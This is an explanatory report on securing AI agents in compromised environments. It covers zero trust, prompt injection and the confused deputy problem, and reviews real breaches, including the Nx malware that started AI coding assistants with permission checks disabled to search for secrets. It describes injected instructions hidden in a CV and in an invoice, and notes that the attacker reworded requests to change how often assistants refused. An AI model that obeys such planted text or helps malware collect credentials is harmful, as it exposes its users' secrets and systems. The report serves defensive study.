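# AI agents in compromised environments and the limits of perimeter security

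## Network perimeters, zero trust and AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions over several steps, using tools such as a file system, a web browser or an email account. Most agents work on networks that engineers designed for people and conventional software, and they read the documents, logs, sensor readings and messages from other programs on those networks. Some of that material may come from an attacker. An agent is working in a compromised environment when an attacker already controls at least one computer, device, service or data source that it uses. Security engineers were planning for intruders inside the network long before such agents existed. They settled on segmentation and zero trust, which organisations now try to apply to agents.

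### Perimeters, lateral movement and segmentation

Perimeter security filters traffic at a network's edge and largely trusts what is inside. An architects' practice, for example, might have ten laptops, a file server for drawings, a printer-scanner, and a computer the bookkeeper uses to pay the firm's bills. A firewall, a filter for network traffic, sits between these machines and the internet and blocks most connections that outsiders try to open. Traffic between two machines in the office never passes through it.

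Suppose an attacker gains control of the printer because nobody has updated its software in years. From there the attacker can reach the file server, find a password in a document, and use it to log in to the bookkeeper's computer. This movement from one system inside a network, or from one trusted organisation, to the next is called lateral movement. It does not always require special software. MITRE's *Lateral Movement*, an entry in a public catalogue of security techniques, also covers intruders who use legitimate credentials and the system's own tools, which may be harder to notice.

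Segmentation divides a network into parts so that a compromise of one does not open the others. The practice could put the printer in its own segment and allow it only one outgoing connection, to the file server folder where scans arrive. *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uses "macrosegmentation" for boundaries between whole areas of a business and "microsegmentation" for much smaller zones, sometimes drawn around a single workflow.

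*Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the Network and Environment Pillar* (2024), a guide from the US National Security Agency, describes how criminals broke into an American retailer in 2013, starting with the login of a heating and air-conditioning contractor. The retailer had let the contractor onto its corporate network to monitor energy use and temperatures, but had not properly separated that access from its tills, which the contractor had no reason to reach. The criminals took the details of about 40 million payment cards.

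A segment boundary limits which machines may connect, but it usually does much less to control what they send over a permitted connection. An attacker who has compromised the architects' printer can therefore still put any document into the scans folder. This is a modest risk as long as only people open that folder.

### From Operation Aurora to zero trust

In mid-December 2009, Google detected an intrusion into its corporate systems that became known as Operation Aurora. A month later, Google's public statement *A new approach to China* (2010) disclosed that the attackers had stolen intellectual property and targeted at least twenty other large companies. Kent Walker (2022), Google's president of global affairs, later described security at the time as often "crunchy on the outside, chewy in the middle" and acknowledged that Google had built strong perimeter defenses but allowed broad access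 inside them.

According to Walker, Aurora led Google to start BeyondCorp, an internal redesign of how employees reach the company's systems. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) describes Google's plan to do away with its privileged internal network and move its corporate applications onto the internet. *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019) gives the rules that replaced that network. Access depends on what Google's systems know about the person and the device, not on the network they connect from, and those systems check every request.

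Tishbi and colleagues give less dramatic reasons for the change. They write that by 2011, staff were working from hotels and buses, contractors needed only a few internal systems, some services had moved to outside clouds, and people regularly brought compromised devices inside the perimeter. They do not mention Aurora, which probably triggered the change, though Google had several other reasons to make it.

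The idea of zero trust is older than BeyondCorp, so Walker's remark that BeyondCorp "pioneered the concept" is a little generous. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as SP 800-207, traces the idea to earlier work at the US Department of Defense and to the Jericho Forum, which in 2004 publicised the case against relying on a single outer defence. It credits the name to John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester. It defines zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate decisions about each request, with the least privilege possible, "in the face of a network viewed as compromised," and expands this definition into seven tenets. Least privilege means giving a person, program or agent only the access that its task needs. A zero trust design does not grant trust based on network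 location, so a laptop on the office network gets the same scrutiny as one in a café.

Something other than the laptop should do the scrutinising. CISA sets out six steps for this, which would work as follows in the architects' office. When an architect tries to open the salary file, the request goes to an enforcement point, a component in front of the file server that allows or blocks requests according to policy. The enforcement point sends the details (who is asking, from which laptop, over what connection) to a policy decision point. The decision point applies the firm's rules and may also use other records, such as the health of the laptop, the architect's training status or reports of current threats. It logs its decision and returns it to the enforcement point, which then opens or refuses the connection. Someone who takes over the architect's laptop can send requests in the architect's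 name but cannot change the rule about salaries.

Rose and colleagues advise moving enforcement points as close as possible to each resource, which keeps the area of unexamined trust small. They compare the space behind an enforcement point to an airport boarding area, where passengers, crew and airport workers have all come through the security checkpoint, mix freely and treat one another as trusted. The checkpoint can do nothing about what happens beyond it.

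### The agent loop, prompt injection and the confused deputy

The architects now have an agent handle supplier invoices. It reads a new file in the scans folder, decides the file is an invoice, calls the accounting program to look up the supplier, reads the result, and repeats the cycle until it has drafted a payment. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the same cycle in Codex, the company's coding agent. A single turn can involve hundreds of tool calls, and the prompt, which is the text the model uses to work out its next step, grows as the turn goes on.

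The contents of that prompt are the main source of the problem. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a guide by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, notes that these systems insert data from tools and stored memory into the model's prompt, and that this greatly increases the opportunities for attack. The bookkeeper's instructions, the supplier's record and the scanned invoice all end up as text in the same prompt.

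Prompt injection is text placed in material that an agent reads, which the agent then follows as if it were an instruction. The term dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. An applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. The applicant needs no access to the system beyond the ability to submit a CV.

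The title refers to an older flaw, in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by writing queries that keep commands and data separate. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts each token, or fragment of text, from all the text before it. David C concludes that there may never be a complete fix for language models, and that filters, special training and markings around untrusted text only make attacks less likely to succeed. This conclusion is based on how the models work, and experiments are needed to determine how much these measures reduce the risk for a particular agent.

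Security researchers call a program in the CV-scorer's position a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority tricks into using it for them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells "a nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user who had no permission to write to that file named it as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the billing records.

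The compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own installation, and no way to keep them apart when it opened a file, though no single line of its code was at fault. Hardy proposed passing "capabilities" instead of file names. These are tokens that both identify a file and authorise writing to it, so a user could give the compiler only authority the user already had. David C doubts that any repair of this kind will work inside a language model, which he calls "inherently confusable." He wants designers to focus on ordinary, non-AI safeguards around the model that limit what it can do once confused.

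An agent in this state can pass zero trust's checks. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) call it a "hijacked authorized agent", meaning one with valid credentials whose actions an attacker is steering. They are writing about supercomputers shared by many research groups, but the same problem applies to the architects' invoice agent. Its login is genuine and it has permission to draft payments, so it passes both the identity check and the permission check. Li and colleagues write that existing defences check "identity, but not intent." Their argument is strongest where an agent inherits all of its user's permissions, as on the clusters they describe. A hijacker can do much less with an agent that can only draft payments to known suppliers.

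### Where the compromise may lie

The severity of a compromise and the defences that still work depend on what the attacker controls. The worst case is full control of the agent's host, the computer it runs on. The attacker can then read the agent's passwords and access tokens (digital credentials that let their holder use a service without logging in again), change its instructions, or launch it for their own purposes. The model's caution can't prevent any of this, so only checks on other machines still help. Li and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the attacker starts without administrator rights on the cluster. They do include a milder, related case, in which a stranger's job on the same machine leaves malicious text in a shared temporary folder for the agent to find.

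An attacker who controls only a device or data source that the agent reads, such as the architects' printer, gains far less. The attacker can influence what the agent reads but does not get its passwords or tools, so any further access depends on what the agent does with the text. The agent can seldom ignore that text. Li and colleagues observe that ordinary work on research clusters depends on treating shared data as trustworthy, and an agent that processes scanned invoices cannot do its job without reading the scans.

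A compromised tool or service is worse than a compromised data source because data flows in both directions. Whoever controls the architects' accounting program sees what the agent sends to it, chooses what it returns, and may falsify what it does. The agent requested the reply, so its arrival doesn't look suspicious. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a hypothetical company that gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because every action appears under the agent's own identity.

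The attacker may also control another agent. If the architects had a second agent to sort the mail and pass on the bills, the invoice agent would receive its messages as routine internal handovers. The agencies warn that if one agent fully trusts another, a compromise of the trusted agent can spread to the first and then to others. This is also lateral movement, carried out through messages. Li and colleagues describe a version that is hard to spot because each agent looks harmless when examined alone. One hijacked agent leaves confidential data in a shared folder, and a second picks it up and sends it out.

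### Planted instructions and false facts

An attacker in control of the printer could leave either of two documents in the scans folder. One is an invoice with a planted instruction, a hidden passage directing the agent to send the firm's client list to an outside address. The other is an ordinary-looking invoice from a real supplier with the wrong bank account number. It contains a false fact but no instruction, so an agent that pays it is doing the job the bookkeeper described. Both problems appear in one of the joint guide's scenarios, where a malicious tool feeds harmful instructions into a group of agents and incorrect information then spreads because the agents trust each other.

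The planted instruction and the wrong account number need different defences. Against the instruction, the firm can try to ensure that the agent uses scanned material only as information and never follows instructions in it. It can also have an enforcement point refuse any action that handling invoices does not require, such as sending out the client list. Neither measure stops a payment to the wrong account, because the invoice contains no hidden instruction to detect and the agent is permitted to pay suppliers. The firm can catch the wrong number by checking it against a source the attacker does not control, such as last year's invoices or a call to the supplier on a number the firm already had. Such checks are of little use against an instruction, because an instruction is neither true nor false.

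Zero trust has the same weakness because a decision point relies on records about people and devices. Tishbi and colleagues warn that unreliable records lead to wrong access decisions and, at worst, make systems more vulnerable. If a compromised laptop reports that it is fully up to date and nobody checks, the decision point can apply its rules correctly and still let the attacker in.

Anyone who deploys an agent on a network like this one has to decide how the agent should treat input from a device that may be compromised. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that agents consider how far they can trust a data source when they make decisions. This is sensible, but it leaves the judgement to the model, which is the part of the system that an attacker can confuse.

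It is also unclear how far zero trust and segmentation carry over to agents. Zero trust covers them in principle, since Rose and colleagues count applications and other non-human entities among the "subjects" whose requests need checking. But the architects' agent is allowed both to read the scans folder and to use the accounting program, so it connects two parts of the network that the firm had deliberately separated. Text from a compromised printer can then influence a payment without any forbidden connection. To catch that, an enforcement point would need information about the agent's current task and what it had just read, as well as its identity.

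## Three break-ins through trusted systems: a webcam, a neighbour's Wi-Fi and a chat service

The architects' printer is an invented example, but attackers have used ordinary neighbouring systems in much the same way. Investigators published details of three such break-ins in 2024 and 2025. In each, the victim had a good defence at the obvious way in, but the attackers came through a webcam, a neighbour's computer or an online chat service instead. None of the break-ins needed prompt injection, and only the one through the chat service involved AI. But AI agents read from and log in to systems like these, so anyone who wants to reach an agent or its data could exploit the same weaknesses.

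### A webcam without endpoint protection

Endpoint protection is security software that runs on individual laptops and servers. A common kind, endpoint detection and response (EDR), monitors what programs do on a machine, isolates files that look malicious and alerts the security team. It can catch an intruder who got past the firewall, but only on machines where it is installed.

*Camera off* (2025), by the cybersecurity consultancy S-RM, describes an attack on an organisation that had this software. S-RM helped with the response. The attackers were from Akira, a criminal group that copies its victims' data, encrypts the originals and then demands money. Akira accounted for 15% of the incidents that S-RM handled in 2024, more than any other group. CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2024, updated November 2025), a joint advisory with the FBI and other agencies, puts the group's proceeds at about $244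 million.

Akira got in through an internet-facing remote access system. It installed a legitimate remote management program so it could come back, and copied data out. Late in the attack, it used remote desktop, a standard tool that helped it blend in with the administrators, to move to one of the organisation's Windows servers, where it tried to launch its ransomware. The EDR software quarantined the file before Akira could unpack it.

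By then Akira had scanned the internal network and found several webcams and a fingerprint scanner. One webcam had critical security flaws and no EDR, and it ran a small version of Linux, for which Akira already had ransomware. Akira took over the camera, ran the ransomware on it and encrypted files across the network through ordinary file-sharing connections. The EDR software on the server had no malicious program to quarantine, because the program was running on the camera. The server received only requests to read and overwrite files, which are normal for a file server.

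The camera was on the same network as the servers, and nothing on that network stopped it from opening a file-sharing connection, although nobody had decided to trust it with the organisation's files.

Nobody was watching the camera, for practical reasons. S-RM doubts that it had enough storage for any EDR software. It adds that organisations tend to update the systems that matter most to the business, while cameras and similar devices are often left out of security audits and keep their default passwords. More expensive equipment can have the same problem. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, found a different group hiding in storage arrays, load balancers and wireless access point controllers, none of which support antivirus or EDR software. Even when a machine has EDR, attackers may remove it, as Akira has done in other attacks, according to CISA and its partners.

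Victims had EDR on at least part of their network in 40% of the incidents that S-RM handled in 2024. Having the software therefore doesn't guarantee protection, though the figure can't be used to estimate how often EDR works, because a consultancy like S-RM mostly sees attacks that got through. S-RM attributes the failures to partial coverage, a lack of active monitoring and faulty configuration.

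The organisation got one warning when its EDR software quarantined the file, which showed that someone inside the network was trying to launch ransomware. The security team probably had little time to act, because Akira began attacking the camera soon after choosing it. The team was not monitoring the camera, so it missed the jump in file-sharing traffic between the camera and the server. Webcams don't normally rewrite a server's files, so even a simple alarm on that traffic might have worked.

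S-RM recommends at least monitoring the traffic of such devices. It also suggests putting them on a network segment that servers and workstations cannot reach, or limiting their connections. Its other suggestions are to update the devices, change their passwords and switch them off when not in use. SC Media reports that fixing the webcam's flaws could have prevented the attack. That seems fair for the route Akira took, but Akira had found other devices on the same network and might have tried one of those next, while a segment boundary would have applied to all of them.

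None of this would have prevented the data theft, which Akira finished before it accessed the camera. That part of the attack began at the perimeter. Akira often enters through a virtual private network (VPN), a service that lets staff connect to the office network from elsewhere, when the organisation does not require a second login factor such as a code from a phone. S-RM does not say whether this victim required one. CISA, in guidance on replacing VPNs, counts more than 22 flaws that attackers have exploited in VPN break-ins to gain broad access to victims' networks.

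A flaw in a VPN lets an attacker in, but the attacker gets broad access only because the network behind it is open. The webcam case therefore shows a weakness in the perimeter model as well as poor maintenance. Someone had neglected the camera, and the network's design let an attacker get from it to every shared file.

### A neighbour's computer and the office Wi-Fi

In *The Nearest Neighbor Attack*, Koessel, Adair and Lancaster (2024) describe a break-in that their security firm, Volexity, investigated in 2022. The victim, which they call Organization A, was in Washington, D.C., and worked on projects involving Ukraine. In the weeks before Russia's invasion, a Russian state group widely known as APT28 or Fancy Bear broke in to get information about those projects.

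The attackers guessed the passwords of three employees at Organization A, but its internet-facing logins also required a second factor. The office Wi-Fi accepted the same passwords without one, but, as TechTarget's *Volexity details Russia's novel 'Nearest Neighbor Attack'* (2024) recounts, the attackers were thousands of miles away.

They got round this by breaking into organisations nearby. They found a computer at Organization B, across the street, with a wired network connection and a Wi-Fi adapter. They controlled it remotely over the wired connection and used its adapter to join Organization A's Wi-Fi with an employee's password. According to SecurityWeek's *Russian Cyberspies Hacked Building Across Street From Target for Wi-Fi Attack*, they had also broken into Organization C, from which they connected to the Wi-Fi of both A and B. They had broken into one of the neighbours through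 a VPN that didn't require a second factor.

Organization A relied on distance to protect its Wi-Fi, which admitted anyone with a valid password who was close enough to pick up the signal. This seemed safe as long as an attacker had to stand outside the building. *Nearest Neighbor*, by the security vendor Kaspersky, notes that people usually consider wireless networks fairly low-risk because they think of them as reachable only locally. It also suggests that neighbouring organisations may take fewer precautions because they don't expect spies to be interested in them. Organization A's security thus depended on the least careful organisation within range, even though it had given its neighbours no access and had no say over their precautions.

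The same assumption explains why the Wi-Fi got so little attention. The Volexity team thought organisations had spent several years adding two-factor authentication to internet-facing services, or removing them, but had not taken the same care with Wi-Fi.

Volexity noticed unusual activity on Organization A's network in February 2022, and the investigation took about a month and a half. The attackers had securely erased files and relied heavily on tools that come with Windows, which left little that looked out of place. According to CyberInsider, detailed logs from the wireless controller and the cooperation of the neighbouring organisations revealed the attackers' full route. Organization A could not have worked out this route from its own records alone, because the computer that joined its Wi-Fi belonged to someone else. Volexity had trouble identifying the group until April 2024, when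 Microsoft published details of a tool it considered unique to APT28.

After a month in which the repairs seemed to be working, the attackers got in again through the guest Wi-Fi. One system was reachable from both the guest Wi-Fi and the wired corporate network, where the valuable data was, although Organization A believed the two networks were completely isolated from each other. The attackers used that system and an account whose password nobody had reset to get back to the data.

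In this second entry, a single overlooked machine joined two parts of Organization A's network that a diagram would have shown as separate. Isolation may fail even when an administrator has set it up correctly. Unit 42's *When Wi-Fi Encryption Fails* reports research, presented at a 2026 security conference, that found ways around client isolation, a feature meant to stop devices on the same Wi-Fi network from reaching one another. The weaknesses affect equipment from several major vendors. Organisations need to test their segment boundaries from the inside, and repeat the test whenever they add a machine.

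Volexity recommends securing Wi-Fi as carefully as a VPN by requiring a second factor or a certificate, which is a digital identity document that a company can install on its own devices. It also recommends separate networks for wireless and wired connections. Volexity judges that the attack worked only because the Wi-Fi had no second factor. This is true of the first entry, but the second used the guest network, and stopping it would have required proper isolation and a complete password reset.

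Organization A knew how to use a second factor and required one for internet-facing logins, but not for its Wi-Fi, which it regarded as already inside the perimeter. An organisation that makes the same assumption could follow every rule about internet-facing services and still have the same gap.

### The access tokens of a chat service

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, sells software to sales teams. Drift can connect to a company's other services, including Salesforce, where many businesses keep their customer records and support requests. The connections involved in this break-in used access tokens. An administrator approves a connection once, and Drift receives a token that it then uses whenever it needs data.

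Between 8 and 18 August 2025, an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an advisory from Google's threat intelligence group, gives these dates and attributes the thefts to the tokens rather than a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though fewer may have lost data.

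The stolen tokens let the attacker skip the customers' login procedures altogether. A second factor protects only the moment when the administrator approves the connection. In an earlier notice about thefts from customers of Snowflake, a data storage company, Salesloft had reassured its own customers that its staff could reach Snowflake only through a login that required a second factor.

Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, where the company posted its findings, traces the thefts to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code. The attacker had access to this account from March to June 2025 and used it to download code, add a guest user and set up automated workflows. The attacker then got into the part of Amazon's cloud where Drift ran and took the customers' tokens. Mandiant, which Salesloft hired to investigate, dates the start of the intrusion to 22 March, more than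 four months before the first thefts from customers.

Mandiant also found that the attacker had searched for secrets, such as passwords and keys, and had copied some that Salesloft kept in its programs' settings. Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* points out that there is no public explanation of how the attacker first got into GitHub, so the published root cause is incomplete.

The attacker moved laterally across several organisations, and the customers' data was probably not the final target. Larsen and colleagues judge that the attacker mainly wanted credentials. After exporting the records, the attacker searched them for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens for Snowflake. A password pasted into a support request could give access to another system, perhaps at a different company.

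Neither end of the connection got enough scrutiny. According to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access*, Salesloft did not notice the intruder in its GitHub account for months. Its customers could not see into Drift's cloud. If they looked, they could see only an approved application using its own token to read records it had permission to read.

Salesloft announced that it had detected a security issue in Drift, without saying how. On 20 August it worked with Salesforce to cancel all of Drift's Salesforce tokens. The attacker had deleted the export jobs, but the logs survived, so customers could check what the attacker had taken. Salesloft at first said that the incident did not affect customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce. Google corrected this on 28 August, reporting that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and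 used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google now advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

Salesloft's first repair was risky. It asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which meant giving new tokens to a service whose compromise nobody had yet traced. Mandiant's final timeline of the intrusion runs until 5 September, the day Salesloft took Drift offline. Salesloft said it saw no evidence of continuing malicious activity, and Salesforce soon disabled the connection as a precaution. Still, it is safer to find out how the thief got the original tokens before issuing new ones.

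Salesloft could cancel the tokens it managed centrally, but customers who had connected Drift to other services with their own keys had to cancel those themselves, one service at a time. By the time Drift returned on 16 September, Salesloft had replaced passwords and tokens, improved its logging and reduced what privileged users could do. It restored Drift's connections to outside services gradually. As part of its work with Mandiant, Salesloft also stopped the use of personal access tokens to reach the GitHub account.

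Some customers were less exposed because they had given Drift less access. Sophos (2025), a security company, used Drift without a direct connection to Salesforce, which it said significantly reduced the risk to its customers' data. Its Secureworks business had shut down its own copy of Drift, with all its connections, in April. The attacker was already in Salesloft's GitHub account by then, but had not yet stolen anything from Drift's customers. Elastic, a software company, investigated although it had received no notice that the incident had affected it. Its Salesforce records were safe, but one email account had been exposed through Drift Email. These cases suggest that customers should keep a list of what each outside service can reach and delete connections they no longer use.

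Segmentation also worked in one place, between Drift and Salesloft's main application. Mandiant checked this separation and found no evidence that the attacker had gone beyond limited reconnaissance in the main application. The boundaries between Drift and its customers were much weaker, and a single store of tokens gave the attacker access to hundreds of organisations.

Drift and Salesforce are both cloud services, and the stolen data went from Salesforce to the attacker without crossing the customers' office networks. A firewall at a customer's office could not have detected or stopped the theft. Salesloft lacked basic controls, which meant that it had left secrets in its code and had not removed an intruder from its GitHub account. For the customers, the main weakness was a standing permission they had granted to another company and seldom had reason to review.

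### How the three would have fared under zero trust

Of the three break-ins, zero trust would have dealt most easily with the one through the neighbour's Wi-Fi. The attackers had real passwords, so checking only the account would have let them through. Google's BeyondCorp rules also check the device. The computer across the street belonged to another organisation, so it would not have had Organization A's certificate or been on its list of devices. Joining the Wi-Fi would have gained the attackers nothing by itself. To get further, they would have had to take over one of Organization A's own computers, which is possible but would have meant getting past whatever protection it had.

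The webcam would probably have failed the same check. By the time Akira reached it, the group had been moving between machines as if it were an administrator, and may well have had a working account for the file shares. But the requests to overwrite those files came from a camera, and no sensible policy would allow that. This assumes an enforcement point in front of the file shares themselves. An organisation that applied zero trust only to its web applications and left its file server on an open internal network would have had no protection here. Zero trust might also have limited the earlier theft of data, depending on which accounts Akira had and what they could read.

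The Drift thefts would have passed the identity checks. The token was genuine, the customer had approved the application, and the application had permission to read the records. There was no employee to ask for a second factor and no company laptop to inspect. Least privilege would have reduced the loss by limiting the token to the fields Drift needed, but the thief could still have read all of those fields.

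Other evidence could have exposed the thief. Clari/Salesloft told customers that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of internet addresses. The thief's requests came from elsewhere, in many cases through Tor, a network that hides where its users are. Salesforce accounts that accepted Drift's token only from Drift's addresses would have refused those requests. Clari/Salesloft now recommends such restrictions for its Clari product. Limits on export volume might also have helped, because the thief was exporting records in bulk.

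Filtering by address is an old perimeter technique, but it is compatible with zero trust and useful in this case, which zero trust's identity checks would have missed. Under zero trust, a familiar address is no reason to trust a request, but an unfamiliar one can still be a reason to distrust it. However, the attacker had been inside Drift's own cloud environment, and requests sent from there might have come from an approved address, which the filter would have let through.

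A hijacked AI agent would get past the filter too, because it sends its requests from the usual machine. Like Drift, a service that runs agents for many customers also has to store their tokens, in this case for email, calendars and records. Someone who steals those tokens can use them directly, however well the agents resist manipulation.

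## AI coding assistants on infected computers: the Nx attack of August 2025

On 26 August 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of Nx, a tool that developers use to build and test software. Anyone who installed one also ran a hidden program that searched their computer for passwords and tokens. If the program found an AI coding assistant, it started the assistant and used it in the search. These assistants are AI agents that read files and run commands on a developer's computer, so in this attack the agent was running on a compromised machine. Google's threat intelligence group, which calls the malware QUIETVAULT, lists its use of AI tools as observed in real operations.

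### How the malware reached developers

Developers install Nx from npm, a public registry of software packages, about six million times a week. OSV's *MAL-2025-41443*, which reproduces the Nx team's security advisory, traces the attack to a workflow the team added on 21 August. The workflow, a script that GitHub runs automatically, was meant to check the titles of proposed code changes, but a flaw let it run part of a title as a command. This was similar to prompt injection, because text that should have been data worked as an instruction, although no language model was involved.

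Someone pointed out the flaw on the social network X that night. The team removed the workflow the next afternoon, but it remained in older branches, which are parallel copies of the code. The team believes that on 24 August the attacker used one of these branches to reach a second workflow, which publishes Nx, and stole its npm token.

The first malicious version appeared at 6:32 pm Eastern time on 26 August. A user reported the problem at 8:30 pm, but nobody on the Nx team noticed the report for almost an hour and a half. npm removed the main packages at 10:44 pm.

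Some victims had no Nx projects but had Nx Console, an add-on for the VS Code editor that installed the latest version of Nx to check its version number. Opening the editor during those four hours was enough to run the malware.

In *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account of the attack, Strumpflohner explains that the malicious versions lacked a provenance label. On recent Nx releases, this label was a signature showing that the team's own publishing system had produced them. The team could tell from the missing signature that the packages had come from elsewhere, but npm still let people install them because nothing required one.

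### What the attacker took

The malware copied GitHub and npm tokens, along with environment variables, settings where developers often keep passwords for other services. It then used the victim's GitHub login to create a public repository (a project folder) and posted the data there.

*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the cloud security company Wiz, counts more than 1,700 users whose secrets leaked in this way. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025) reports 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 of the repositories, about half of which still worked when the company checked. More people may have run the malware, because it uploaded data only where GitHub's command-line program was installed and could create a repository. On other machines, it may have collected secrets without sending them anywhere.

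GitHub soon took the repositories down, but this did not cancel the tokens published in them. Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day later. GitHub cancelled most of them by the evening of 30 August, but by then attackers had used some of them to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counts over 6,700 of these from at least 480 accounts, while GitGuardian counts 10,767. The newly public repositories exposed thousands more working credentials. In a third wave, starting on 31 August, attackers published over 500 repositories belonging to a single organisation.

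Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes how an intruder took control of one company's cloud systems by lateral movement through connections the company had approved. An employee opened a code editor with Nx Console, and the malware stole the employee's GitHub token. The intruder used it to obtain the credentials of an automated GitHub account. The company had set up its Amazon cloud to trust its GitHub workflows, so this account could get temporary access there, with enough permission to create a new administrator. The intruder gained full administrator rights less than 72 hours after the token was stolen, then copied files and destroyed production servers and databases.

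Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations, and the vast majority said this was the first sign they had received of a problem. The malware often left its evidence in developers' own GitHub accounts, which their employers' logs did not cover.

### How the assistants responded

The malware looked for the command-line versions of Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q. It tried to start them with their permission checks switched off and prompted them to help find valuable files.

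Wiz estimates that about half of the victims had at least one of these assistants, while GitGuardian found one on 33% of the systems it examined. Some assistants failed to start because the user's account had run out of credit, a login had failed, or Claude still required approval to run without permission checks. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests it received. Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly. Gemini refused less often, but almost a quarter of its attempts failed because its default settings confined it to the project folder. In many other cases, the assistant searched only the folder containing Nx and produced 14 or 15 harmless files. Overall, Wiz found that the use of AI led to stolen data in under a quarter of cases.

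GitGuardian's count is similar. Of 366 systems where the malware targeted an assistant, only 95 produced the requested list of files. GitGuardian suggests that many assistants refused and calls this an unintentional but valuable security control. This probably overstates the role of refusals. If a quarter of the 366 had refused, that would explain about 90 of the 271 failures, leaving some 180 to other causes, such as faulty settings and folder limits. The two companies' samples differ, so this is only a rough estimate.

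The refusals also depended on wording. The attacker rewrote the request during the attack, and Wiz found that one change led to more refusals. A more patient attacker could have tested different versions of the request beforehand on their own copy of the assistant.

The assistants contributed little to the theft. Wiz found fewer than 100 working secrets in more than 20,000 files stolen with their help, compared with over 2,000 in the leak as a whole. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* notes that the attacker could easily have searched for the files with an ordinary system command. Wiz thinks that AI offered more flexibility and a chance of avoiding detection, but was less reliable. This trade-off has probably improved for attackers since, because current assistants are much more capable than those of August 2025.

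### The Trivy extension in 2026

In February 2026, attackers used the same method through an editor extension for Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. *CVE-2026-28353 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, records that version 1.8.12 of the extension contained code designed to use a local AI coding agent to collect sensitive information and send it out. Van der Zee and Burckhardt reported in *Unauthorized AI Agent Execution Code Published to OpenVSX* that the next version also contained malicious code. That version ran assistants in highly permissive modes and could have put the results in a GitHub repository, as the Nx malware had.

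This attack also began with a stolen token. VPN Central's *Aqua Trivy Extension Hit by AI-Powered Supply Chain Attack* reports that the token gave the attackers control of Trivy's GitHub project, from which they could publish to OpenVSX, a marketplace for editor extensions. The malicious code was not in the project's public source code, so a developer who read the source before installing the extension would not have found it. OpenVSX removed both versions on 28 February.

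### Why the request looked like the user's

An operating system sets a program's permissions largely according to the account it runs under. The Nx malware ran under the developer's account, so the operating system treated its actions as the developer's. It could start an assistant as the developer would, and the assistant received the malware's request through the channel meant for the user's instructions.

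In the case of the architects' scanned invoice, the firm could at least tell its agent to treat documents as information and never as orders. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) proposes a similar defence for coding agents. The agent trusts the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and the user's private settings, but not project files or the output of commands. This makes sense when the attacker controls only the project files. But malware running under the user's account can write the request and change the settings, so the agent would trust instructions that came from the malware.

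The compiler in Hardy's confused deputy story had a permission that its user lacked. An assistant on a personal laptop has the same access as its user, as *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) notes. The malware already had that access, so the assistants were not quite confused deputies.

A careful assistant could still have found the request odd, since few programming tasks involve searching a whole computer for valuable files. The request came without any earlier conversation, in a session with permission checks turned off, and the assistant might have been able to find out that an installation script had launched the session. But developers also search their own machines for exposed passwords and run assistants from scripts. If the assistant had asked the user to confirm the request, the question would have gone to the malware that started the session.

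The operating system is in a better position because it can track which program started which, confine an assistant to one folder regardless of who gives the instructions, and require a fingerprint before releasing a stored key. But it cannot determine whether the developer wanted the search. Only the developer can confirm that, and the confirmation has to come through a channel the malware doesn't control. For example, GitHub could ask for confirmation on the developer's phone before making a private repository public.

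*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of the risks of coding with AI, describes the related open problem of making an agent's authority depend on where an instruction came from as well as on the agent's permissions. In the Nx attack the apparent source was false, so a record of the source would have helped only if something the malware could not reach had made it.

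### Defences on a host that an attacker controls

Once an attacker fully controls a computer, no software on it can reliably protect itself. An attacker with administrator rights can falsify what the operating system reports to a program, so a coding assistant that checks which program launched it may get a false result. The attacker can also click "yes" on the assistant's confirmation prompts.

The attacker can also tamper with the assistant's own software. *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (Hall, 2026) reports that in October 2026, a version of the official Claude Code extension with a hidden backdoor appeared on the marketplace of Cursor, a code editor. Attackers can also steal the assistant's credentials without using the assistant. *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) describes malware that does this.

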